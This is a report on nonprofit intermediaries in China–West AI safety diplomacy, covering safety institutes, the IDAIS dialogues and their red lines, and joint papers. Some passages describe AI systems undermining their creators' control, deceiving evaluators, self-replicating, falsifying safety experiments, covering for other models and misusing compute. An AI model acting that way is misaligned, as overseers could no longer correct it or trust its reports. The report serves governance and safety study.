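# Nongovernmental intermediaries in AI safety exchanges between China and the West

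## What these intermediaries are and why they exist

Nongovernmental intermediaries in AI safety are private organisations that carry information, people or proposals between Chinese and Western AI experts. The two best known are the Safe AI Forum, which runs meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing. AI safety here means the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, whether from people who use a model to build a weapon or attack a power grid, or from a system that its makers can no longer control. China and the United States lead the development of frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. But the government bodies that study these models in the West have no regular working relationship with their nearest equivalents in China, and private organisations fill part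 of that gap.

### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, both institutes test models from companies in their own countries for abilities that would help in a biological or cyber attack. They also do research, for instance on "safety cases", in which a developer sets out step by step why its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

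The British one is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Its access to models depends on voluntary agreements with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Asia Society's June 2026 briefing, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

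An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, usually focused on a specific risk. In an invented example, testers want to know whether a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous chemical. They write or choose a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, in this case 200 questions on ingredients, reactions and handling. The model gets 60 right. A determined user would try harder than the testers just did, so they improve the prompts, give the model a search tool or train it further, and the score rises to 110. This work is called elicitation, and without it a low score may only mean that the testers gave up early. A separate run might count how often the model refuses to answer, which measures its safeguards rather than its knowledge.

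Two laboratories can use the same 200 questions and still get results that are not comparable, if only one let the model use a search tool or if they scored partly correct answers differently. Much of the institutes' joint work goes into this problem. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), their first shared guidance, completed in July 2026, covers the choice of objective and benchmark, the settings under which a model produces its answers, scoring rules, elicitation and log keeping.

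### A network without China

The institutes began to work together formally in November 2024, when the US Commerce Department hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. AISI listed the same ten in July 2026. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, as the British government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops the word "safety", and the network's stated purpose is now the science of measurement.

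China has never been a member of the network of institutes, though it took part in the diplomacy that led to it. It sent a delegation to Bletchley Park and signed the declaration, which referred to an "internationally inclusive" research network. Chinese representatives also attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but China was not among the countries that promised there to build a network of institutes. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) records the explanations that observers discussed in private. China may have been slow to create an institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina could not determine which explanation was right, and no later account has clearly done so.

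China's exclusion is only partial. Individual Chinese experts joined some of the San Francisco sessions, and the network publishes its guidance, so a tester in Shanghai can read it. But China is not included in the sessions where members show each other their tools and go through what went wrong. China has also built its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in July 2026 with headquarters in Shanghai. It is not a substitute for a network of model testers. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, note that no major Western democracy joined it and that its work is training and infrastructure for developing countries.

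### CnAISDA, the Chinese counterpart

China does have a body that it presents as its AI safety institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, made its debut in February 2025 on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Eight institutions founded it:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI)
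- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research body under the industry ministry

CnAISDA is a coalition, not an agency. Its Chinese name includes the word "network", and its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Canada, France and India also assembled their institutes from existing bodies, but the form had a particular use in China. During 2024, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had set up institutes and websites in what looked like bids to become the national institute. Singer and colleagues argue that a coalition spared the government from choosing among them. It also gave a platform to a few people respected both in China and abroad, above all Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computer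 science's highest prize), and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet.

Singer and colleagues found in June 2025 that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China abroad, that it did not appear to be built for testing frontier models, and that it seemed to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget. Its website existed only in English, which suggests it was meant for a foreign audience. The same three researchers repeated the finding later that year in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. By then, CnAISDA had hosted panels at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and reissued a set of voluntary safety commitments by Chinese companies. DeepSeek had signed the earlier version but was missing from the new one.

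CnAISDA probably still does not test models itself at the end of 2026, but the evidence is thinner than the number of sources suggests. Asia Society wrote in June 2026 that the network does no testing although several members do, but its footnote leads back to the Carnegie study, so it only repeats the 2025 finding. A workshop that CnAISDA organised in Shanghai on 18 July 2026 provides better evidence. According to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), Yao presented new safety benchmarks and automated evaluations as the work of a Tsinghua team, and a researcher from the Shanghai laboratory presented a scheme for grading how mature an organisation's safety work is. The organisers credited none of this to CnAISDA, which they described as a collaborative network and a platform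 for dialogue.

The organisers also said that CnAISDA would "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation". That is a larger ambition than the Carnegie researchers saw in 2025, though research on evaluation still falls short of testing a company's model before release. The organisers' account doesn't mention staff or budget, but this tells us little because a notice about an evening workshop would be unlikely to mention them. The 2025 finding remains the latest real evidence on staff and budget.

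### Who tests models in China

The member institutions do the testing. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes evaluations of frontier risks and has run them with Inspect, the British institute's testing software. CAICT, a state-affiliated academy, runs safety and security assessments that Chinese companies can register for; the newsletter ChinAI reported on the first batch for 2026. BAAI also tests models. Outside the coalition, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, directed by the scientist Zeng Yi, appears to evaluate Chinese models. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which Zeng worked on, sets out a framework for evaluating frontier risks.

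The Chinese state is slowly moving into the field. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities had begun to build a national safety benchmark for AI models. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Chinese standards also let developers commission safety assessments from third parties and provide for outside bodies to test open models. But China still has no single evaluator with both the expertise and the authority to judge frontier risks, and its regulators focus mainly on whether a model's output complies with state content rules.

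Chinese AI developers publish few safety test results. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine had results at or before launch. The companies may well have tested more in private. Foreign researchers can partly make up for this by running their own tests, because many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can run the model. But these tests don't show what the developer found or thought worth testing.

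The obvious remedy would be for Western institutes to approach Chinese organisations themselves, as AISI has done in the past. Singapore has worked with BAAI on adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. American officials have mostly not tried. In Asia Society's judgement, they had "not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community" as of June 2026, a criticism that includes CAISI. In March 2025 Washington put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars organisations under US jurisdiction from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The listing does not forbid conversation, but technical conversation is hard to distinguish from technology transfer, and AI Frontiers expected this uncertainty to discourage contact.

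### Dialogue tracks and the four jobs of an intermediary

Diplomats classify these contacts by who takes part. Track 1 dialogues are official talks between governments. The United States and China held one on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue after the American administration changed. In September 2026 they agreed on a new one, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts.

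In a track 2 dialogue, experts and former officials meet unofficially and speak for themselves. They can try out ideas that no government has approved, but their agreements are not binding. In track 1.5 talks, serving officials also attend. CnAISDA's July workshop came close to this, since its more than 70 participants included science officials from foreign embassies. Intermediaries work mainly in track 2, though some of their work is not dialogue. They do four kinds of work, and most intermediaries do more than one.

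**Translating** means making one side's documents and debates intelligible to the other. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", as DigiChina points out, so a Chinese paper on "AI *anquan*" may concern runaway systems, hackers or national security. CAICT published a framework under that heading in 2018, before today's AI safety community had taken shape. A translator has to know which meaning is intended. Among the organisations in this report, Concordia AI does the most translating, through its newsletter *AI Safety in China* and a yearly report on the state of the field.

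**Convening** is the Safe AI Forum's main activity. Concordia AI also runs a forum at the World AI Conference, and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have long held talks on AI and national security. Conveners largely decide who takes part, though they have little control over what participants say.

**Writing jointly** produces a text that people from both sides have signed. The International Dialogues issue such statements. Academics also write together without an intermediary. Yao and Xue, for example, joined Western colleagues in writing a 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. A Concordia AI employee, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government commissioned from an international group of experts.

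**Connecting testers** means giving the people who run evaluations access to methods, tools and results from the other side. Concordia AI comes closest to doing this. It wrote a risk management framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory in July 2025. It also tests Chinese and foreign models on a public monitoring platform, and launched the platform's second version in July 2026. Connecting testers is the most delicate of the jobs, because a good set of questions about chemical weapons is dangerous to share. In advice summarised by AISI, the Canadian institute recommends that evaluators be open about aims and methods but withhold sensitive test data on weapons and cyber attacks, as well as ways to bypass a model's safeguards.

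## The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are closed meetings where Chinese and Western scientists discuss extreme risks from AI and then sign a public statement. There have been five since October 2023, held near Oxford and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. The Safe AI Forum, a small American nonprofit, runs them.

### The Safe AI Forum

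The scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Yao, of Tsinghua, both hold the Turing Award. Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop the meeting with FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, and then founded the Safe AI Forum in late 2023.

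According to FAR.AI's profiles *Fynn Heide* and *Conor McGurk*, Heide had studied Chinese AI policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, and Chinese technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, and McGurk had led a team of engineers at Meta. The rest of the staff was small. According to the profiles *Saad Siddiqui*, *Isabella Duan* and *Lilian Hughes*, Siddiqui was a former management consultant with a Tsinghua master's degree, Duan had worked on model evaluations as an intern at Google DeepMind, and Hughes, who ran the events, had done the same job at the Alan Turing Institute in London.

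At first the forum was a project of FAR.AI, which acted as its fiscal sponsor. Under this arrangement, common among American charities, an established nonprofit receives donations and takes legal responsibility for a project that has no charitable status of its own. FAR.AI has given different dates for the separation. *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, a page on its website, puts it in the second half of 2024, but *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced it as complete only in May 2025. The handover probably took months. It began once the forum had obtained charitable status, and *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) still described the forum as a FAR.AI project in mid-September 2024. The two organisations remain close, and Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, joined the forum's board in a personal capacity.

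The forum also does research, advises other nonprofits and runs workshops. It takes no money from AI companies, according to IDAIS.

### How a dialogue works

Heide had co-written a guide to this kind of meeting, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide 2023). It recommended inviting mostly people with technical training, from at least American and Chinese institutions, with nobody representing a government. It proposed catastrophic risk from misaligned AI as the subject, meaning risk from systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. It also recommended including people from other countries, so that outsiders would be less likely to see the event as a US–China contest.

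The actual meetings broadly follow this plan, with some departures. The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* include people close to government. A senior official of Singapore's media and technology regulator and the head of the country's AI safety institute signed in Venice, and two staff members of the state-affiliated academy CAICT signed in Shanghai. That puts the dialogues near the border between track 2 and track 1.5. Guest and colleagues also suggested neutral places such as Singapore or Switzerland, but two of the five meetings were in China.

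The forum's Chinese partners for the Shanghai meeting were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, both founding members of CnAISDA. Its partners for meetings elsewhere were Western: the Berggruen Institute, a think tank that owns a building in Venice, and the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative. The Chinese partners probably matter most for access, since a small foreign nonprofit could hardly bring in senior Chinese officials on its own. Contact continues between meetings. In March 2026, a month before the London dialogue, Heide led a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua for a joint seminar, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

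A dialogue lasts two to four days. In Beijing and Venice, the scientists spent the first day on technical and policy discussions, which became the basis of the statement, and presented the result to officials or other policymakers on the second. In London, the participants drafted and signed their statement within three days. The organisers don't publish who writes the first draft, but someone very likely arrived in London with one, because the statement has a dozen detailed recommendations, many with technical conditions.

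The public gets the statement, the names of the signatories and a short account of the event, but not who argued for what, which proposals failed or which officials came. Guest and colleagues recommended keeping individual remarks confidential under something like the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. They thought this would let people speak freely. Chinese participants may need the protection more because their institutions are under stronger political influence.

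The people who sign an IDAIS statement are not always the people who attended the dialogue. IDAIS lists Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and Turing Award winner from the University of Toronto, among the participants and signatories of the Beijing dialogue in March 2024. But Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue about the 2025 World AI Conference, describes his trip to Shanghai in July 2025 as apparently his first visit to China. If so, Hinton joined the Beijing meeting remotely or signed afterwards. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai dialogue but is not listed as a signatory.

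### Ditchley Park, October 2023

The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. IDAIS dates it 31 October 2023, the day before the summit at Bletchley Park opened. About 20 people signed the statement, including the four conveners as well as Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the Beijing scientist Zeng Yi, and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of BAAI.

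Their main request was for an international process to coordinate policy on advanced AI. The statement, published in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* on the website of CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, calls on governments to prevent the worst outcomes from malicious or careless actors and to "rein in reckless competition". The signatories warned that users could easily get around the safety filters of existing models, that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons, and that future systems might escape human control altogether.

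### Beijing, March 2024: the red lines

The second dialogue, on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced the series' best-known proposal. About 25 people signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Russell, the policy scholar Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Senior people from Chinese companies also signed, including Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance.

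A red line is a capability or behaviour that developers agree no AI system should have or show. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five, which the signatories called a non-exhaustive list:

1. **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans have expressly approved this and help with it. The line covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
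2. **Power seeking.** No system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
3. **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
4. **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
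5. **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, while the power-seeking line forbids an act. Forbidding an ability is much stricter, because a model that could copy itself would be over the line even if it never did so. In principle, these lines are also easier to test before release, because an evaluation can measure what a model is able to do. The deception line affects how far tests of the other four can be trusted. If a model can reliably fool the people who examine it, good results on those lines are weak evidence that it stays within them.

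But terms like "unduly" and "substantially" can't be tested as written. A tester needs to know how much extra help with a weapon is too much, and for whom. The signatories knew this, and asked for methods to make the lines measurable before any model came close to them. They put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to use rigorous evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that a model would not cross a line.

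To enforce the lines, the signatories proposed that each country register models and training runs above a threshold of computing power or capability. National regulators would adopt matching rules against crossing the lines. International auditors would check those rules, and access to global markets would depend on passing the audit. The signatories also called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

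On the second day, the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. IDAIS reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". A press report excerpted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* interpreted their presence as a signal of tacit official endorsement. Their presence shows that the government was willing to let the meeting happen and to hear the result. The reported enthusiasm is harder to assess because the account comes from the organisers, the officials are unnamed, and praising a non-binding list did not commit them to anything.

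### Venice, September 2024: safety assurance

At the third dialogue, from 5 to 8 September 2024, participants tried to work out how a government could tell whether a model was near a red line. The roughly 30 people who signed its statement included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Tino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment; Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhipu AI; and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic.

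Their answer was a "Safety Assurance Framework", which Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, reproduced in full. The framework works in stages:

- **Early-warning thresholds.** Experts set capability levels that indicate a model may be approaching a red line. Models below them need only limited testing.
- **A safety case.** Above a threshold, test results alone are not enough, because they give only a coarse picture of a model. The developer also has to submit a safety case, which for sufficiently advanced systems should cover the company's incentives and lines of responsibility too.
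- **Outside checks.** States should require independent audits before deployment, by third parties with enough access to the developer's staff, systems and records to verify its claims. Above the thresholds, a state could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or deploys it.
- **Monitoring after release.** This could include continuous automated tests, a central database of incidents, and checks that shut a model down if someone uses it outside the conditions that the safety case assumed.

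Suppose, hypothetically, that the early-warning threshold for cyberattacks is breaking into a practice network in half of all attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten goes through routine tests. If its successor succeeds six times in ten, the developer must explain why the model will still be safe, for instance because only vetted users can access it. Outside auditors then check whether the vetting works.

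The signatories wanted countries to recognise each other's frameworks. They also proposed an international body of AI safety authorities to ensure that states adopted a minimum set of precautions, including model registration and "tripwires". Global funds would pay for independent research on safety and on ways for one state to verify another's claims without seeing its secrets. Of the five statements, this one comes closest to a design for a regulator, but it is also the furthest from adoption because it depends the most on governments agreeing to inspections.

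### Shanghai, July 2025: behaviour and third-party tests

At the fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, the signatories declared that some existing systems already showed the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Earlier statements had treated loss of control as mostly a future problem. The 32 signatories included Hinton; Yao; Bengio; Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who also advised Elon Musk's company xAI; Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun; and Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI.

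The "Shanghai Consensus" asks governments to require safety assurance from frontier developers, with models tested thoroughly before deployment, including by third parties and through attempts to make them misbehave, and monitored afterwards. It asks states to agree on verifiable red lines for AI behaviour, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. It also asks researchers to work on systems designed to be safe from the start.

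Much of this repeats the Venice statement, as Concordia AI noted, but the emphasis on behaviour is a change from the Beijing statement. Limits on behaviour can still apply once capable models have the relevant abilities, whereas limits on the abilities themselves become hard to maintain. Enforcing behavioural limits requires someone to monitor deployed models, which is a different job from testing them before release.

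The signatories again met senior officials and company executives after their discussions. Separately, Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member, on 24 July, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). He later met a vice minister of science and technology. The official accounts of the two meetings mention safety only in general terms. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control with the officials, because his public speeches that week were almost entirely about it.

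Shanghai had its own reasons to welcome the meeting. In Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Yao promotes the city as a future world centre for AI safety governance. The article also describes the Shanghai Consensus as the first global call to keep AI systems under human control. That can't be right, because many of the same people had signed a similar call in Beijing sixteen months earlier.

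### London, April 2026: misuse by non-state actors

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, and all four original conveners signed its statement. It focused mainly on what terrorists, criminals and lone individuals could do with AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) carries the statement in both languages. The signatories predicted that non-state actors with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow more slowly.

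The subject suits a US–China meeting because a criminal who shuts down hospitals threatens both governments alike. The signatories could therefore assign the United States and China a particular responsibility to coordinate, without accusing either country. When the worry is that one government might lose control of its AI, any safety measure can look like a concession to the rival.

Their proposals are also more concrete than before. The signatories want governments and developers to jointly set thresholds of cyber capability. A legal compact, rather than voluntary promises alone, would require any model that reaches a threshold to be tested before deployment and, if necessary, delayed. Verified defenders would get access first so that they could fix the weaknesses the model can find. The signatories also asked for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and for graded oversight, based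 on laboratory biosafety levels, that would let authorities examine potentially dangerous models early.

They singled out open-weight models because developers cannot recall them after release. They recommended delaying such releases where the cyber risk warranted it, and removing dangerous biological material from the training data. These recommendations would heavily affect Chinese companies, which release many of their models with open weights, so Yao and Zhang's signatures are notable.

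The signatories asked the leading AI countries to build domestic capacity to evaluate frontier models. This request is more modest than the Venice statement's proposal for an international body, and more practical, since a government can act on it without waiting for the other side.

### What became of the red lines

The Beijing list is a good test of influence because its contents are specific and its date is known. If it had an effect, laws, company policies or official statements should contain traces of it, ideally details that their drafters would not have found elsewhere.

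No country appears to have put the five lines into law, and the proposed system of international audits and market access does not exist. The strongest official statement in China is more general. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for early-warning and emergency response systems, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. This resembles what the signatories had asked for, especially in Venice. But the memo traces China's willingness to discuss AI governance to at least 2017, six years before the first dialogue. The dialogues may have encouraged Chinese leaders in a direction they were already taking, but the speech is not proof of that.

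At the World AI Conference in July 2025, the organisers published a Global AI Governance Action Plan that called for shared platforms and mutually recognised safety testing. The conference opened the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, so there was hardly time for the Shanghai Consensus to shape a plan with 13 proposals. The Venice statement had called for mutual recognition ten months earlier and could have contributed, but mutual recognition is a standard idea in trade and technical standards, so its appearance in both texts is weak evidence that the statement influenced the plan.

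*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, goes further and credits unofficial dialogues, including those at Ditchley and Beijing, with having informed later official negotiations. The timing is consistent with this, since American and Chinese officials met in Geneva two months after the Beijing dialogue. But those talks led to no published agreement, so there is no text to check for the red lines.

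Chinese companies' commitments are no better evidence. The version that CnAISDA and CAICT released in July 2025 includes a promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields", but Concordia AI found that the text does not define those risks, so a company can sign it without accepting any of the five lines.

The best candidate is the risk management framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the same month. It has red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, and strategic deception. These risks cover most of the Beijing list, and the use of both red lines and early-warning indicators matches the Venice design. The laboratory also has personal links to the dialogues. Two of its researchers had signed the Venice statement, and Zhou Bowen had proposed warning lines and red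 lines for AI in July 2024, four months after the Beijing dialogue.

Even here, the laboratory could have taken the framework's structure from Western AI companies, which had already published policies that tie safety measures to dangerous capabilities. The Venice signatories said that they were building on those policies, and Concordia AI itself compares the framework to those used by frontier developers elsewhere. Power seeking, the most distinctive item on the Beijing list, is not one of the framework's headings. The dialogues probably helped to make "red lines" a shared term in this circle and gave its Chinese members a text with Yao's name on it that they could cite. It is much less likely that the laboratory needed the dialogues to write a framework of this kind.

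The phrase also spread beyond the dialogues. In September 2025, campaigners at the UN General Assembly launched a Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. Russell, Bengio and Zeng Yi, all signatories in Beijing, supported it. A year later, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged countries to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. This proposal is close to the first of the Beijing red lines. In October 2026, Hinton and Bengio joined some 400 scientists in calling for a global oversight body, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026).

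Meanwhile, the dialogues have moved on from red lines, and the London statement doesn't use the term. Its signatories wrote that some frontier systems could already execute attacks that used to take specialists weeks, which is at least close to what the Beijing signatories had said no system should be able to do. The London signatories proposed thresholds at which testing and delay begin, rather than declaring that a line had been crossed. Thresholds may be more useful, because a developer who reaches one knows what to do next, while the Beijing list didn't include any steps to take after a violation.

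### The objection to the choice of signatories

All five statements are open to two objections that need separate answers. The organisers choose who attends, and most of the people they choose are senior academics who don't run AI companies.

The complaint about selection is largely correct. Guest and colleagues advised organisers to choose people who would engage constructively, for example because they were keen to improve AI safety. This makes for a productive meeting, but it also means that a consensus among the participants is weak evidence of what AI scientists in general believe. Seven people signed all of the first four statements: Yao, Bengio, Russell, Zhang, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and Gleave and Heide, who ran the organisations behind the meetings. A scientist who thinks fears of runaway AI are exaggerated has little reason to accept an invitation, and nobody publishes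 a list of those who declined.

The complaint that participants lack power applies more to the American side than to the Chinese. The chief executive of Zhipu AI, ByteDance's head of research and a co-founder of StepFun have each signed a statement. The Western signatories of the first four statements include only one employee of a leading AI developer, Bowman of Anthropic, and one outside adviser, Hendrycks. Bowman was not there to make commitments for the company. No Western signatory of those statements listed a post at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing, which leaves large gaps on the Chinese side.

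The organisers never expected the participants to control companies. Guest and colleagues advised telling participants how little influence each of them had, so that nobody would feel betrayed when a participant's institution did something else. They favour starting with technical experts because experts can agree on technical questions while their governments are quarrelling, and can treat a meeting as a shared investigation instead of a negotiation. Each side can then learn from a public statement that serious people on the other side are also worried. That matters if both countries are holding back on safety because each assumes that the other won't reciprocate.

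Gardels, who co-founded the Berggruen Institute and so speaks as a host, also makes a moral argument. He thinks that only "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside can counter the companies and security establishments driving it forward, though "disinterested" doesn't quite fit a group that includes company founders. His precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 onwards. He credits the conferences with a part in several arms control treaties. A commenter on Slashdot's report about the Beijing dialogue made the obvious counterargument that states cooperated on nuclear weapons because the existing nuclear powers wanted to keep their monopoly. The two accounts are compatible, because scientists can work out what an agreement might look like even if governments sign it only when it serves them.

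On this view, the dialogues' value depends on the scientists' access to people in government, which so far they have had mainly in China. Xue Lan advises the Chinese cabinet, and Fu Ying spent a career in China's foreign service. At Pugwash, too, the Soviet participants were closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs. IDAIS describes meetings with senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but none with senior American officials. The closest equivalent was a public meeting on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026, eleven days after the London dialogue, where Xue and Tegmark spoke about existential risk (Tsinghua I-AIIG, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill*, 2026). It was organised by Senator Bernie Sanders, who has no say over the administration's AI policy.

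## Papers and consensus documents written by Chinese and Western authors together

A dialogue statement contains only conclusions and a list of names, while a paper also has to give reasons, so readers can see whether its authors shared an analysis or only agreed on wording. Staff of the Safe AI Forum and Concordia AI have worked on several such texts since 2025. Not all of these are fully joint, as the share of authors at Chinese institutions ranges from nearly half to none.

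### Safeguards for AI that does AI research

The paper with the most even split between Chinese and Western authors grew out of the Beijing red lines. The red line on self-improvement requires explicit human approval, but the signatories had not said what counts as approval once AI agents, working on long tasks with little supervision, do most of a company's research. The Safe AI Forum held a two-day workshop on this question for 20 people. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the result. Six of the 13 authors were at Chinese institutions (Concordia AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and Tsinghua), and four of the other seven worked for the Safe AI Forum. None of the 13 listed a post at a leading AI company.

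The first concern is oversight inside the company. An agent with goals that its developers did not intend could plant dangerous material in training data, falsify a safety experiment, or keep quiet about another model's bad behaviour. It could also use computers meant for experiments to do its own research. The second concern is speed. If AI systems rapidly improve other AI systems, a government may learn of a new weapons capability too late to prepare for it, and a model could keep improving after it is stolen.

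For each worry, the paper has a threshold and two safeguards that developers should have ready before they reach it. A company crosses the first threshold when giving up its AI agents would cost it more productivity than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then:

1. Its staff should thoroughly understand how the company trains its systems, tests them and satisfies itself that they are safe, even if agents do much of the work. They should not let AI systems judge the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them.
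2. It should have tools that detect agents seriously misusing computing power, for instance by starting a training run that nobody authorised. It should also have a plan for restricting the agents or shutting them down.

The second threshold is the point at which agents could bring AI to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. "Catastrophic" means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. By then:

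3. Developers should quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models that they use only internally.
4. They should secure their critical software against insiders, against attackers with very large resources, and against AI systems that try to copy themselves out.

The first threshold is rough but usable, since a company can estimate how much it depends on its agents. The second is much harder to apply. One condition is that the agents need "little compute", which the authors define as less than 100 times what leading developers use for training, so an enormous amount could qualify. They propose no metric for this threshold and describe the routes to such rapid improvement as speculative. They also call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so a developer who crosses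 one has broken no commitment.

### Where official documents agree

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for existing agreement between the two countries in written documents. All eight authors were based in Britain or the United States. Team members fluent in Chinese read the Chinese documents in the original, but the team had no author at a Chinese institution who could dispute their interpretation.

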